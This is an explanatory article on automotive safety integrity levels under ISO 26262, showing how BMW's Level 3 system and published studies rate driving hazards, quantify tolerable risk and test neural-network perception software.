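# Automotive safety integrity levels and sensitivity analysis in assessing automated driving software

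## Safety integrity levels and the software of an automated car

An automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, is a grade that carmakers attach to a safety requirement on an electronic vehicle function such as braking, steering or lighting. The grades rise from ASIL A to ASIL D, and a higher grade requires more rigorous design, review and testing of the hardware and software that fulfil the requirement. A further grade, QM (for "quality management"), is below ASIL A and requires only ordinary quality processes. Engineers set the grade by judging how badly a hazard could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well a driver could avert the harm. The scheme comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles.

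Automotive safety integrity levels work best for functions that an engineer can specify completely and a driver can override. An automated driving system fits neither condition well. Part of its software learns from data to recognise cars and pedestrians, and nobody can fully specify how that software should interpret every possible image. The driver may also be too busy with something else, such as answering e-mail, to override the system.

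BMW faced both problems with the Personal Pilot L3, an option for the 7 Series that drives the car by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind its development, release and approval. Moritz Werling works at BMW, Rainer Faller at the safety consultancy Exida, Wolfgang Betz at the firm Eracons and Daniel Straub at the Technical University of Munich, so this is largely the developers' own account. They warn that their examples give up some realism for clarity, above all in the numbers. The paper's failure probabilities and injury rates therefore illustrate the method and are not evidence of how safe BMW's car is.

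According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW introduced the Level 3 option in March 2024 and left it out of the 2026 facelift, after Mercedes had dropped a similar system from the S-Class. BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) quotes BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, as saying that demand was too weak to make a profit. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the 7 Series still came without the option in November 2026, though development continues. These commercial reasons have no bearing on whether the safety method was sound.

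### Where the levels come from

ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics in industry. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each corresponding to a band of tolerable failure rates. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, while SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, or at most one failure in a hundred million hours.

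The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted this scheme to cars in November 2011. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), applied to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles* followed in December 2018. Its foreword lists new requirements for trucks, buses and trailers among the main changes, and a further part covered motorcycles. A third edition is in preparation, and the draft of Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

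The adaptation removed explicit failure rates from the grading. Under ISO 26262, an engineer sorts each hazard into classes and looks up the ASIL in a table, without calculating how often the function may fail. The ASIL belongs to a safety goal, which is a vehicle-level requirement such as "avoid a collision with a vehicle blocking part of the lane". The more detailed requirements that engineers derive from the goal inherit its ASIL, down to those on single pieces of hardware and software. When suppliers advertise a chip or operating system as "ASIL D", the label can only mean that the product is suited to meeting requirements of that grade.

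For hardware, engineers use numbers again at a later stage. Electronic parts fail at random, engineers can look up how often in failure-rate databases, and the limit for ASIL D hardware is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A software bug, which does not change with use, causes a failure whenever the inputs reach it, and nobody knows in advance how often that will be. Werling and colleagues point out that there is no broadly accepted method for validating software reliability statistically. Standards instead prescribe working methods that past projects have shown to be effective, with more methods required at higher levels. At ASIL B, for instance, Werling and colleagues list automated analysis of the source code and tests that run through every line and every branch.

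A claim that software "meets ASIL B" describes how people built and checked it. The inference that the software therefore rarely fails is based on experience with earlier software, nearly all of which programmers wrote by hand to a specification.

### Who reacts when something fails

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines them by the roles of the human user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle. The level depends on the role that the design assigns to a person, even if the person doesn't perform it. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Each level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer several levels.

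At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. If the system overlooks a stationary car, the driver has to notice and brake, with no warning from the system. BMW's Highway Assistant works this way at up to 130 km/h. The driver may let go of the wheel, but a camera checks that he or she is paying attention, and the driver remains responsible at all times, as BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* explains.

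A level 3 system performs the whole driving task, including watching the road. The driver may look away but has to take over on request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the examples of a traffic jam that clears, a motorway that is about to end and a sudden snowstorm. The driver is the fallback only for events that lead to such a request, and has no duty to spot objects that a working system has missed. The system cannot request a takeover for a pedestrian it has not detected.

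Under the early SAE wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a level 4 system must handle the situation even if nobody responds to its request to take over. It brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", for example a standstill in a safe place. BMW's level 3 car also makes a controlled stop if the driver ignores the signals, so the two levels can look more alike than they are. At level 3 the stop is a backup in a design that expects the driver to respond, whereas a level 4 design must not rely on a driver at all.

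Werling and colleagues show why the difference matters so much for ASILs, using the example of a level 2 lane-keeping assistant. No driver can control a violent steering movement, even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing it is an ASIL D requirement. Engineers can meet that requirement with a steering force limiter, a simple device that does not need to recognise anything on the road. The limiter does not prevent a gentle drift out of the lane, but an attentive driver can easily correct this, so it usually rates only QM. One such failure every 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and test drives can demonstrate a rate like that.

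The split is convenient because it puts the ASIL D requirement on the simple limiter and none on the complicated lane recognition. It no longer works at level 3, because nobody is there to correct the gentle drift. The safety requirements then apply to every component that helps to detect a dangerous situation and react to it.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Werling and colleagues work through one such situation. A car has stopped between two lanes. The vehicle ahead of the automated car steers around it, and the automated car then faces a partly blocked lane.

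Three sensors face forward: a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each sensor and its own software form a channel. In each channel, tracking first turns raw sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Lane estimation then uses camera images, a map and satellite positioning to determine which objects are in the car's own lane. Finally, a safety check uses the car's speed to calculate its stopping distance, with some margin for errors and delays, and requests emergency braking if an object is closer than that. A voter triggers the brakes when at least two of the three channels request it. In ordinary driving a separate comfort channel controls the car, and the emergency request overrides it only when the comfort channel has not responded sufficiently.

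The learned components in this example are the three trackers, which are neural networks. Engineers train each on its own data to make it less likely that all three fail on the same object. The safety checks, the voter and the logic that overrides the comfort channel are short pieces of conventional code, simple enough that the authors treat them as working exactly to specification. In BMW's somewhat more elaborate production system, the comfort channel combines data from all the sensors, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if its current state violates the safety limits computed from two or more individual sensors.

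Learned software therefore comes first in the chain, and everything after it works on its output. If the learned software omits a stopped car from its list of objects, even a flawless safety check on that list will show the road as clear.

### A missed pedestrian

Werling and colleagues use the example of a requirement that the system shall detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m in distance. The system could fail to meet this requirement because a programming error crashed the tracker or a memory cell flipped from 0 to 1. Either would be a malfunction, a departure from specified behaviour through a fault in software or hardware. The system could also fail because the neural network took a person in a dark coat for part of the background, even though the sensor delivered a proper image and every line of code ran as written. This is a performance insufficiency, a hazardous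 limit of a component that works as built.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope. A separate standard, ISO 21448:2022, covers performance insufficiencies. The industry calls the first subject "functional safety" and the second "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

ISO 21448 also covers whether the specification itself is safe, which ISO 26262 largely assumes. If the specification does not require the car to slow for bad road surfaces, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has met its specification. Under ISO 26262 there is no malfunction to analyse, so no safety requirement follows.

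The standards are separate because the remedies differ. Engineers can remove a programming error once they find it, and under ISO 26262 they are expected to resolve every error they identify. They cannot eliminate every miss by a pedestrian detector. Training may make misses rarer, but thorough testing will always find more, and some combination of light, clothing and weather will be new. Werling and colleagues accept this distinction but object to running two parallel processes for one level 3 system. They argue that much of the work is identical, the two sets of documents become inconsistent, and some responsibilities can end up assigned to neither process. They also find ISO 21448 vague on the decisive question of how to turn a tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into a performance figure that engineers can check for a single component. A later document on artificial intelligence in vehicles,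 ISO/PAS 8800, takes such figures as given, so in their view it does not resolve the problem.

BMW's engineers start from the hazard, regardless of its cause, because a missed pedestrian does the same harm whether a fault or a performance insufficiency is responsible. Their method distinguishes between the two causes only later in the analysis. For faults in hardware and software, they apply the ISO 26262 methods for the relevant ASIL. They accept that some performance insufficiencies will remain, model them as random variables and calculate the resulting risk.

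### Risk and two kinds of uncertainty

Risk here means expected harm, which is the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability. Werling and colleagues count harm in injuries, so they express risk as the average number of injuries of a given severity per hour of driving. In an invented example, a situation that arises once in 1,000 hours and leads to a serious injury one time in a million adds 10⁻⁹ serious injuries per hour. "Safe" then means that no unreasonable risk remains, so somebody must still decide how much risk is reasonable.

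Two kinds of uncertainty enter such a calculation. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world. Nobody can predict when a pedestrian will walk onto a motorway or when a brake will fail, and collecting more data makes neither event rarer. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data reduces. For example, the estimate of the car's wheel diameters is rough just after the car starts, which makes the speed measurement less reliable, but further measurements improve the estimate.

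A sensor test involves both chance and incomplete knowledge. Suppose three sensors each face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them. Whether a sensor misses the next pedestrian is a matter of chance, and the engineers do not know exactly how large that chance is. Even a record without misses does not prove that it is zero. The authors average over all the values the chance could have, giving more weight to those that fit the test result, and get failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. This amounts to adding one miss and two trials to each record. The sensor with no misses therefore still has an estimated failure probability of about one in a thousand, which a longer run without misses would lower.

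The authors concede that the two kinds of uncertainty are sometimes hard to tell apart. The distinction hardly matters for the final figure, because both contribute to the same probability. It matters more when the figure is too high, because engineers have to change the design if randomness in the system dominates, whereas more data may be enough if ignorance does.

An ASIL sets how rigorously engineers must develop the parts of a system that fulfil a requirement, but it does not show which component or driving condition accounts for most of the remaining risk. Sensitivity analysis can identify them by measuring how strongly each input of the risk model, such as the car's speed or a sensor's detection distance, changes the estimated injury rate.

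## How a driving hazard is given its level

Carmakers assign ASILs early in a project, before they have chosen sensors or written the software. ISO 26262 calls this step the hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. The engineers start from a description of what the function should do and list the hazards, which are ways the whole vehicle could behave dangerously, such as drifting out of its lane or braking for no reason. They pair each hazard with the driving situations in which it could hurt somebody, and each pair is a "hazardous event". They then rate every hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability and look up its ASIL in a table. Each hazard gets the highest ASIL among its events, and the engineers write a safety goal with that ASIL.

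In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied these steps to a generic system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. They worked at the Volpe Center, a research institute of the US transport department, for the road safety regulator NHTSA. They defined driving situations by four variables: speed, type of road, whether the driver is manoeuvring and whether pedestrians are present. After dropping implausible combinations, such as more than 130 km/h on a local road, they had 48 situations in which to rate five hazards. In one of the resulting hazardous events, a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway leaves its lane and hits a rigid obstacle beside the road.

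Such lists can easily become too long. BMW's engineers keep theirs short by including only the conditions that affect the consequences of a misbehaviour, not those that might cause it. Rain, for example, makes the car more likely to brake too late, but in their analysis it doesn't change what the collision does to the occupants, so they consider rain only later. Even so, Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazards.

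### The three ratings and the table

Severity describes the injuries in the resulting crash. The classes draw on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which accident researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). A hazardous event belongs in the top class, S3, if the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury exceeds 10%, so most people may survive an S3 crash.

Exposure describes how often the car is in a situation where the misbehaviour would be dangerous. The frequency of the misbehaviour itself plays no part in the rating. For weak brakes, the engineers ask how often drivers need to brake hard. The resulting ASIL determines how much the engineers must do to prevent the brakes from failing. They can rate exposure by frequency or duration. Becker and colleagues put high-speed driving on a divided highway in the top class, E4, because it takes up more than 10% of operating time.

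Controllability describes how many people, including the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle, would manage to avoid the harm. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) gives the percentages for controllability and the frequency bands for exposure from the 2011 edition of the standard.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
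|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries; more than 10% chance of AIS 1 or higher | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable; more than 10% chance of AIS 3 or higher | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can avoid it |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death; more than 10% chance of AIS 5 or higher | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can avoid it |
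| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

If any of the three ratings is zero, the event needs no ASIL. The standard's table covers the other 36 combinations:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
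| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the level can be found by adding the three class numbers for severity, exposure and controllability. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Half of the 36 combinations give QM, and only one gives ASIL D.

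Adding class numbers works because the classes are roughly logarithmic. At C1 no more than 1% of people fail to avoid the harm, and at C2 no more than 10%. The exposure classes also rise by roughly a factor of ten, though far less evenly. Adding is therefore a crude way to multiply probabilities, and each step up in ASIL means that failures should be about ten times rarer. Some of the standard's figures follow this pattern exactly. A manufacturer may bypass the ISO 26262 development process for a component with a good enough record in the field. According to Schildbach, the component's incident rate must be below 1,000 in 10⁹ hours for ASIL A, 100 for B, 10 for C and 1 for D. The limits for random hardware failures are less regular, at 10 in 10⁹ hours for ASIL D and 100 for both C and B.

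### Steering, a falling tree and a blocked lane

In BMW's lane-keeping example, no driver can control the violent steering movement, so its controllability class is C3. Werling and colleagues don't state the severity and exposure classes, but these must be S3 and E4 because the hazard is rated ASIL D, which requires the highest class in all three.

The right level is less clear for the gentle drift that a steering limiter still allows. Werling and colleagues suggest C1 and say that this usually leads to QM. In the table, however, C1 leads to QM only if the crash is milder than S3 or the situation is rarer than E4. Drifting off a fast road can kill a car's occupants, and cars spend a lot of time on fast roads, so S3, E4 and C1 would be just as defensible and would give ASIL B. Becker and colleagues rated insufficient steering with an attentive driver this way.

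For the other two examples, BMW's engineers calculate the risk before they look at the table. For a situation that arises suddenly and is soon over, they multiply four numbers:

injury rate = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here λ_s is how often the situation arises per hour of driving, p_b is the probability that the car then behaves hazardously, p_c is the probability that this leads to a collision, and p_i is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the given severity.

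Werling and colleagues consider a tree falling onto the motorway just in front of the automated car. They assume that Germany has had one reported case in ten years and, to be cautious, count one every five years. The car always keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so the tree is dangerous only if it falls into the gap between them. This gives a λ_s of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about once in 400,000 years for somebody who uses the system for 400 hours a year. They also assume that the car never reacts (p_b = 1), that it always hits the tree (p_c = 1) and that one such collision in ten causes severe injury (p_i = 0.1). The result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, which they accept without any countermeasure. The standard doesn't require a rating either, because the exposure class is E0.

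The partially blocked lane, in which a car has stopped between two lanes, is far more common. In the example, fleet data show one such encounter every 50 hours, so λ_s is 0.02 per hour. The stationary car cannot get out of the way, and the engineers define the scenario so that a car that fails to react always crashes, so p_c is 1. Accident statistics for similar crashes suggest that one in ten is fatal. A system that never reacted would cause 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours.

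Werling and colleagues allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour and solve the equation for p_b:

p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The system may therefore fail in at most 5 out of 10 million encounters, or one in two million. A single sensor is unlikely to be that reliable, so BMW's design uses three. A detailed simulation later replaces these preliminary figures.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to derive the ASIL from classes of severity, exposure and controllability rather than from this probability. The crash can be fatal (S3), the situation arises a few times a year (E2) and nobody can avert the collision (C3). The class numbers add up to 8, so the safety goal "avoid a collision with a partially blocking vehicle" is rated ASIL B.

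These two results are not very consistent. One encounter every 50 hours and 5 failures in 10 million encounters give 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. That is the limit for random failures of ASIL D hardware, whereas ASIL B hardware may fail ten times as often. The inputs are invented, but the comparison shows that a numerical target can be much stricter than the hardware failure limit for the same hazard's ASIL.

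The formula is slightly different for situations that last for a while, such as following a lorry. The engineers multiply the share of driving time spent in the situation by the rate of hazardous behaviour per hour, and then by p_c and p_i as before. Werling and colleagues consider a case in which the permissible failure rate for automatic lane changes turns out to be unrealistically low for the planned sensors. They advise removing lane changes from the product, which eliminates the hazard before anyone has to develop software for it.

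### What an inattentive driver does to the rating

Changing one rating by one class moves the ASIL by one step, unless the sum stays in the QM range. The blocked lane would be ASIL C at E3 and ASIL A at E1. Controllability can change by two classes at once, because a driver who could easily have corrected an error may not be watching. An S3, E4 hazard then goes from C1 to C3, which raises it from ASIL B to ASIL D.

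Becker and colleagues found this jump for four of their five hazards. They rated level 2 twice, once assuming a driver who watches the road as intended and once assuming one who doesn't.

| Hazard of the lane-centring system | Level 1; level 2 with attentive driver | Level 2 with inattentive driver; levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, car leaves the lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, car leaves the lane | D | D |
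| System stops working unexpectedly | B | D |
| Faulty handover between driver and system | B | D (at levels 4 and 5 only if a person can take over) |
| System obstructs other vehicle systems | B | D |

Too much steering is rated ASIL D throughout, in line with BMW's steering example. The other ratings depend on how attentive the driver is assumed to be. For a level 2 car, the ASIL differs by two steps depending on whether the driver looks at the road or at a phone, although the car is technically the same. Becker and colleagues justified the level 2 rating for a distracted driver with reports of drivers misusing such systems and with experiments on reaction times. In one experiment, distracted drivers needed about 0.7 seconds to steer after a lane departure warning. Other studies suggested that drivers need about ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels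 about 20 m in 0.7 seconds and almost 280 m in ten.

Monitoring the driver can make a large difference to a level 2 system's rating. Becker and colleagues give the lower ratings only to systems whose design ensures that the driver stays engaged, and a warning in the owner's manual does not meet that requirement.

Published analyses also differ in which hazards they rate for an ASIL. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, part of the documentation for its open-source driving software, covers low-speed vehicles and analyzes hazards separately by cause. One HARA covers malfunctions and leads to ASILs, while another covers performance insufficiencies. Both produce safety goals. BMW's engineers, by contrast, rate each hazard only once.

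### How far experts disagree

If changing one class changes the ASIL by one level, it matters whether two teams would choose the same class. Khastgir and colleagues tested this with twelve practitioners from Europe and North America. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in the ISO 26262 committee's discussions, and four were engineers who applied the standard in their work. They formed three groups, which all rated the same two hazardous events for a driverless pod: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking without reason. The pod had a top speed of 25 km/h and an emergency stop button, but no steering wheel or pedals.

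In the first of four 25-minute rounds, the three groups' ratings were ASIL A, B and C for the collision, and QM, A and B for the unnecessary braking. The organisers then reshuffled the groups. In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C, which requires stringent development. The third rated it QM, which is three steps lower and requires only ordinary quality processes.

Khastgir and colleagues hoped fixed rules would help, so before the third round they gave the groups tables for deriving severity from obstacle type and the speeds involved, and controllability from braking capability, distance, speed and time to collision. The groups again gave three different ratings for each event in that round. In the fourth round they still disagreed about the collision, by up to two steps, but all rated the unnecessary braking ASIL A.

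The groups agreed less than their identical result suggests. Two groups rated the severity of the unnecessary braking S1, and the third rated it S2. Since all three sums must equal 7, the third group must have offset its higher severity rating with a lower class for exposure or controllability. The participants had also been discussing the same two events for well over an hour by then, so their ratings might have converged without any rules.

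The organisers gave no rules for exposure because they were almost certain everyone would choose E4. For the collision, however, exposure varied more than the other two ratings. Controllability varied more with the rules than without them, and some of the rules were strange. For example, with hard braking, less than 6 m to the obstacle and less than a second to impact, a pod slower than 11 km/h got C2 and a somewhat faster one got C1, although the slower pod should be easier to stop.

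Three groups are too few to estimate how much teams in industry disagree. The participants also knew little about the pod, and some asked for more information. A real project team has months and a full description of the system, so I expect its ratings to be more consistent. But a real team is also under pressure that the workshop lacked. Khastgir and colleagues note that higher ASILs cost more to develop, which gives companies a reason to prefer lower ratings. At the very least, a reviewer needs more than the ASIL to understand a hazard, including the three ratings and the reasons for them.

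### Controllability and exposure without a driver

A common objection is that controllability doesn't apply to a car without a driver. Shastry (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, argues this on the grounds that the people in the car are merely users of a service. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate controllability at automation levels 4 and 5, so they chose C3 as the most cautious option. Schildbach expects the rating to generally rise to C3 from level 3 upwards.

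Shastry thinks that assigning C3 to every hazard leads to excessive ASILs and could make cars much more expensive to develop, test and produce. This is possible, but the effect is limited because the C3 column, on the right of the table, still runs from QM to ASIL D. The blocked lane gets only ASIL B with C3, and C3 is accurate there because nobody in or around the car can avert the collision. Elsewhere C3 may be too strict, because the definition includes other road users. If an automated car brakes for no reason, the driver behind can often brake too.

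Shastry's objection is more convincing where the vehicle has its own backup. Becker and colleagues assumed that no other system would take over if lane centring failed at level 4 or 5, because no regulation requires one. Even if a manufacturer installs a second steering system, the controllability rating does not improve, because it is based only on what people can do.

I find the problem with exposure more serious. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, point out that the standard treats exposure as a fact about the world that engineers can look up before they design anything. That is reasonable for a car with a human driver, whose habits don't depend on the function under analysis. But an automated driving system sets its own speed and distance, so it influences which situations it gets into.

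Their example is a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on a dry road. A human driver who expects full braking may hit a pedestrian, so engineers would ask how often drivers need to brake harder than 4 m/s². An automated system that knows about the fault can slow down and leave a larger gap. If its designers have programmed it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will seldom need more than 4 m/s² anyway. The exposure rating then depends on the design, although the design is supposed to follow from the rating.

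Warg and colleagues add that exposure varies with time and place. Snow is seasonal, and pedestrians run across some streets much more often than others. A single exposure class for the whole life of the car doesn't reflect this variation, even though the car could adapt its driving to current conditions. They also doubt that anyone can list all relevant situations for an automated system unless its operational design domain is very limited. BMW's traffic-jam system has such a domain, so the traditional HARA is more workable there than for a robotaxi.

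### The tolerable risk behind the table

The table implies an acceptable level of risk without stating it. The decisions that S3, E2 and C3 give ASIL B, and that ASIL B hardware may fail at a certain rate, together set roughly how many deaths are tolerated. Werling and colleagues reconstruct the order of magnitude from the hardware limit for ASIL D and the class definitions, and find it comparable to a benchmark called minimum endogenous mortality. This benchmark is based on the death rate of the age group with the lowest mortality, about 2 in 10,000 per year. A new technology may add one twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 per year. For somebody who drives 400 hours a year, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of driving.

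The figure isn't unreasonable, but engineers cannot replace it with another one. This is awkward for automated driving, where manufacturers commonly use a different criterion, the positive risk balance. It requires the automated system to cause fewer injuries of each severity than human drivers do in the same conditions. BMW's version has three overlapping categories: light injuries or worse, severe injuries or worse, and deaths. For each of them,

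k × (injury rate of the system) < (injury rate of human drivers)

where k is a safety factor greater than 1. In an invented example, human drivers cause 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours. The human rate for severe injuries or worse is then 150 in 10⁹ hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The falling tree would use up 0.4% of that. The human rate for deaths is 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the budget for the blocked lane is a tenth of it.

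Werling and colleagues limit their comparison to crashes that the system causes, leaving out collisions that result from other people's misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. This makes sense for judging the system, but a passenger who wants to know the total risk of a journey would need to count those collisions too.

The positive risk balance and the ASIL table can give different results, partly because human drivers are safer in some conditions than in others. The positive risk balance is therefore stricter for a system that operates where people rarely have serious accidents. The table doesn't account for this difference, so its ASILs may be too low there. The positive risk balance also limits the sum of all risks, whereas the table is applied to each hazard separately. If engineers split the blocked-lane scenario into several narrower ones, each rare enough for E1, each would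 get ASIL A instead of B, even though the car would meet just as many blocked lanes.

The level also depends on how many hours a year the system is used. With one blocked lane every 50 hours, somebody who uses the system for 400 hours a year meets eight, which fits E2. At 600 hours it is twelve, or one a month, which fits E3 and raises the hazard to ASIL C. The permissible failure probability remains 5 in 10 million, because the budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths applies to each hour of driving. The positive risk balance doesn't change either, since human drivers would also have more accidents in 600 hours than in 400. Werling and colleagues conclude that ASILs become more conservative as use increases.

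This is a limited criticism of the table. Somebody who spends more hours in the car runs a higher risk per year, and a limit on annual risk should become stricter with use. One criterion limits how much danger a person may face in a year, and the other tests whether the machine is better than the driver it replaces. The effect also depends on rating exposure by frequency. If the engineers rate a situation by its share of driving time, more hours of the same kind of driving leave the class unchanged.

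### Proposed remedies and their costs

Shastry would replace controllability with a "risk mitigation factor" that rates how well the vehicle itself can respond to a fault in the time available. This would give a manufacturer credit for a second steering system. To use it, however, engineers have to list the vehicle's possible reactions to each fault and estimate how long they take. This requires knowing a good deal about the design before rating the hazard, which worsens the circularity that Warg and colleagues found in exposure. Engineers might also count on a reaction that depends on software nobody has written yet.

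Other researchers keep the three ratings and try to make them more consistent. Kemmann (2015), in *SAHARA*, proposes a structured, model-based analysis that relies less on the experience of individual experts. Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, use a vehicle simulator. In their case study, they ran scenarios based on standard test procedures and switched off an emergency braking system without warning the simulated driver, who never braked. The speed difference at impact indicates the severity, and the time left before the collision indicates how well an average driver could have avoided it.

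Two teams using the same simulation and rules would get the same result, whereas Khastgir and colleagues' groups did not. The method requires a functional model of the system, a vehicle simulator, software to connect them, a set of scenarios, a description of the possible failures, and rules for converting the results into classes. People still have to write those rules, and they can disagree about them just as they disagree about the ratings. A crash simulation also doesn't show how often a situation occurs on the road, so exposure has to come from another source. The time an average driver would have had to react is irrelevant for a car without a driver, so the method seems most useful for the driver assistance systems for which Sini and Violante developed it.

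Werling and colleagues want a revised or new standard to link each ASIL to a range of failure rates, as IEC 61508 does for its safety integrity levels. They also want it to let manufacturers apply a separately prescribed limit for the total risk. For the blocked lane, the engineers would calculate the permissible failure rate and look up the corresponding ASIL. They wouldn't need to sort their estimates into classes first, and the ASIL could no longer conflict with the calculation.

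Warg and colleagues would drop the traditional hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for automated driving. They start by setting a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from frightened pedestrians to deaths. They then divide all conceivable incidents into types that don't overlap, such as collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h. Each type gets its own maximum frequency, which becomes a safety goal. In one illustration, 70% of these slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones, so 70% of their frequency counts toward the maximum for light injuries and 30% toward the maximum for moderate injuries. For every class of consequence, the contributions of all incident types must add up to less than the maximum for that class.

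This makes the safety goals complete, because every possible accident belongs to some type. Engineers still need to analyse driving situations to show that the car will meet its goals. The budgets also raise ethical questions that are hidden in the ASIL table. Warg and colleagues note that a low total number of deaths would hardly be acceptable if the victims were all children, just because the system has more trouble avoiding them. They expect some people to object to any explicit budget for deaths and injuries. I think those people are really objecting to the deaths, which the present table also allows, and that a published figure at least lets people argue about it.

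The practical objections are stronger. Engineers would need reliable data on how often each situation occurs and how badly people get hurt. They would also need to show that the software meets its failure rate, and there is no broadly accepted method for doing so. Schildbach warns that the failure rates already in ISO 26262 are targets for the development process, and that finished systems usually do far better. He considers these targets too lax for automated vehicles, so the committee would have to agree on new figures rather than attach today's to the ASILs.

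## What a level requires of software, and where learned components do not fit

The ASILs do not yet have agreed failure rates for software, so developers rely on the working methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development. Its tables mark each method for each ASIL as "++" (highly recommended), "+" (recommended) or "o" (no recommendation either way). Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* that a project must either deliver everything the standard asks for or argue convincingly why a step is unnecessary.

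Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce the table for handling errors in the software architecture:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Graceful degradation means a system with a fault carries on with reduced functions, for instance at a lower speed. Independent parallel redundancy means a separate path performs the same task. The standard highly recommends both at ASIL D but neither at ASIL B, so developers working at ASIL D have to build a second path or explain why they did not.

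Other methods are required at lower levels too. BMW's two-out-of-three brake voter, an ASIL B component, needs static analysis, in which a tool searches the source code for errors without running it. It also needs full branch coverage, so each decision in the code must come out both ways at least once during testing.

Full branch coverage is a weak check on such a voter. If the code contains a single decision, two tests are enough, one in which all three channels request braking and one in which none does. A faulty voter that brakes on a single request would pass both, and so would one that requires all three. At ASIL D the standard also highly recommends a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must then show that each input can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests here. In one of them, only the camera and the radar request braking,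 and a voter that requires all three requests would wrongly fail to brake. In another, only the camera does, and a voter that acts on a single request would wrongly brake.

All of these tests need someone who knows the right answer. The voter's right answer is easy to work out, because "at least two of three" is a complete specification.

### The same methods applied to a neural network

The trackers that feed the voter are neural networks. A neural network multiplies the pixel values of an image by numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. Training sets the weights, and a large network can have hundreds of millions of them. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research on testing such systems and held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. They concluded that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature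 of neural networks, citing code inspection and structural coverage as examples of the conflict.

Branch coverage is easy to achieve for an image-recognition network because the program carries out much the same instructions for every image. One image may be enough to reach nearly every line and branch. A network with random weights, which cannot recognise anything, would achieve the same coverage as a well-trained one.

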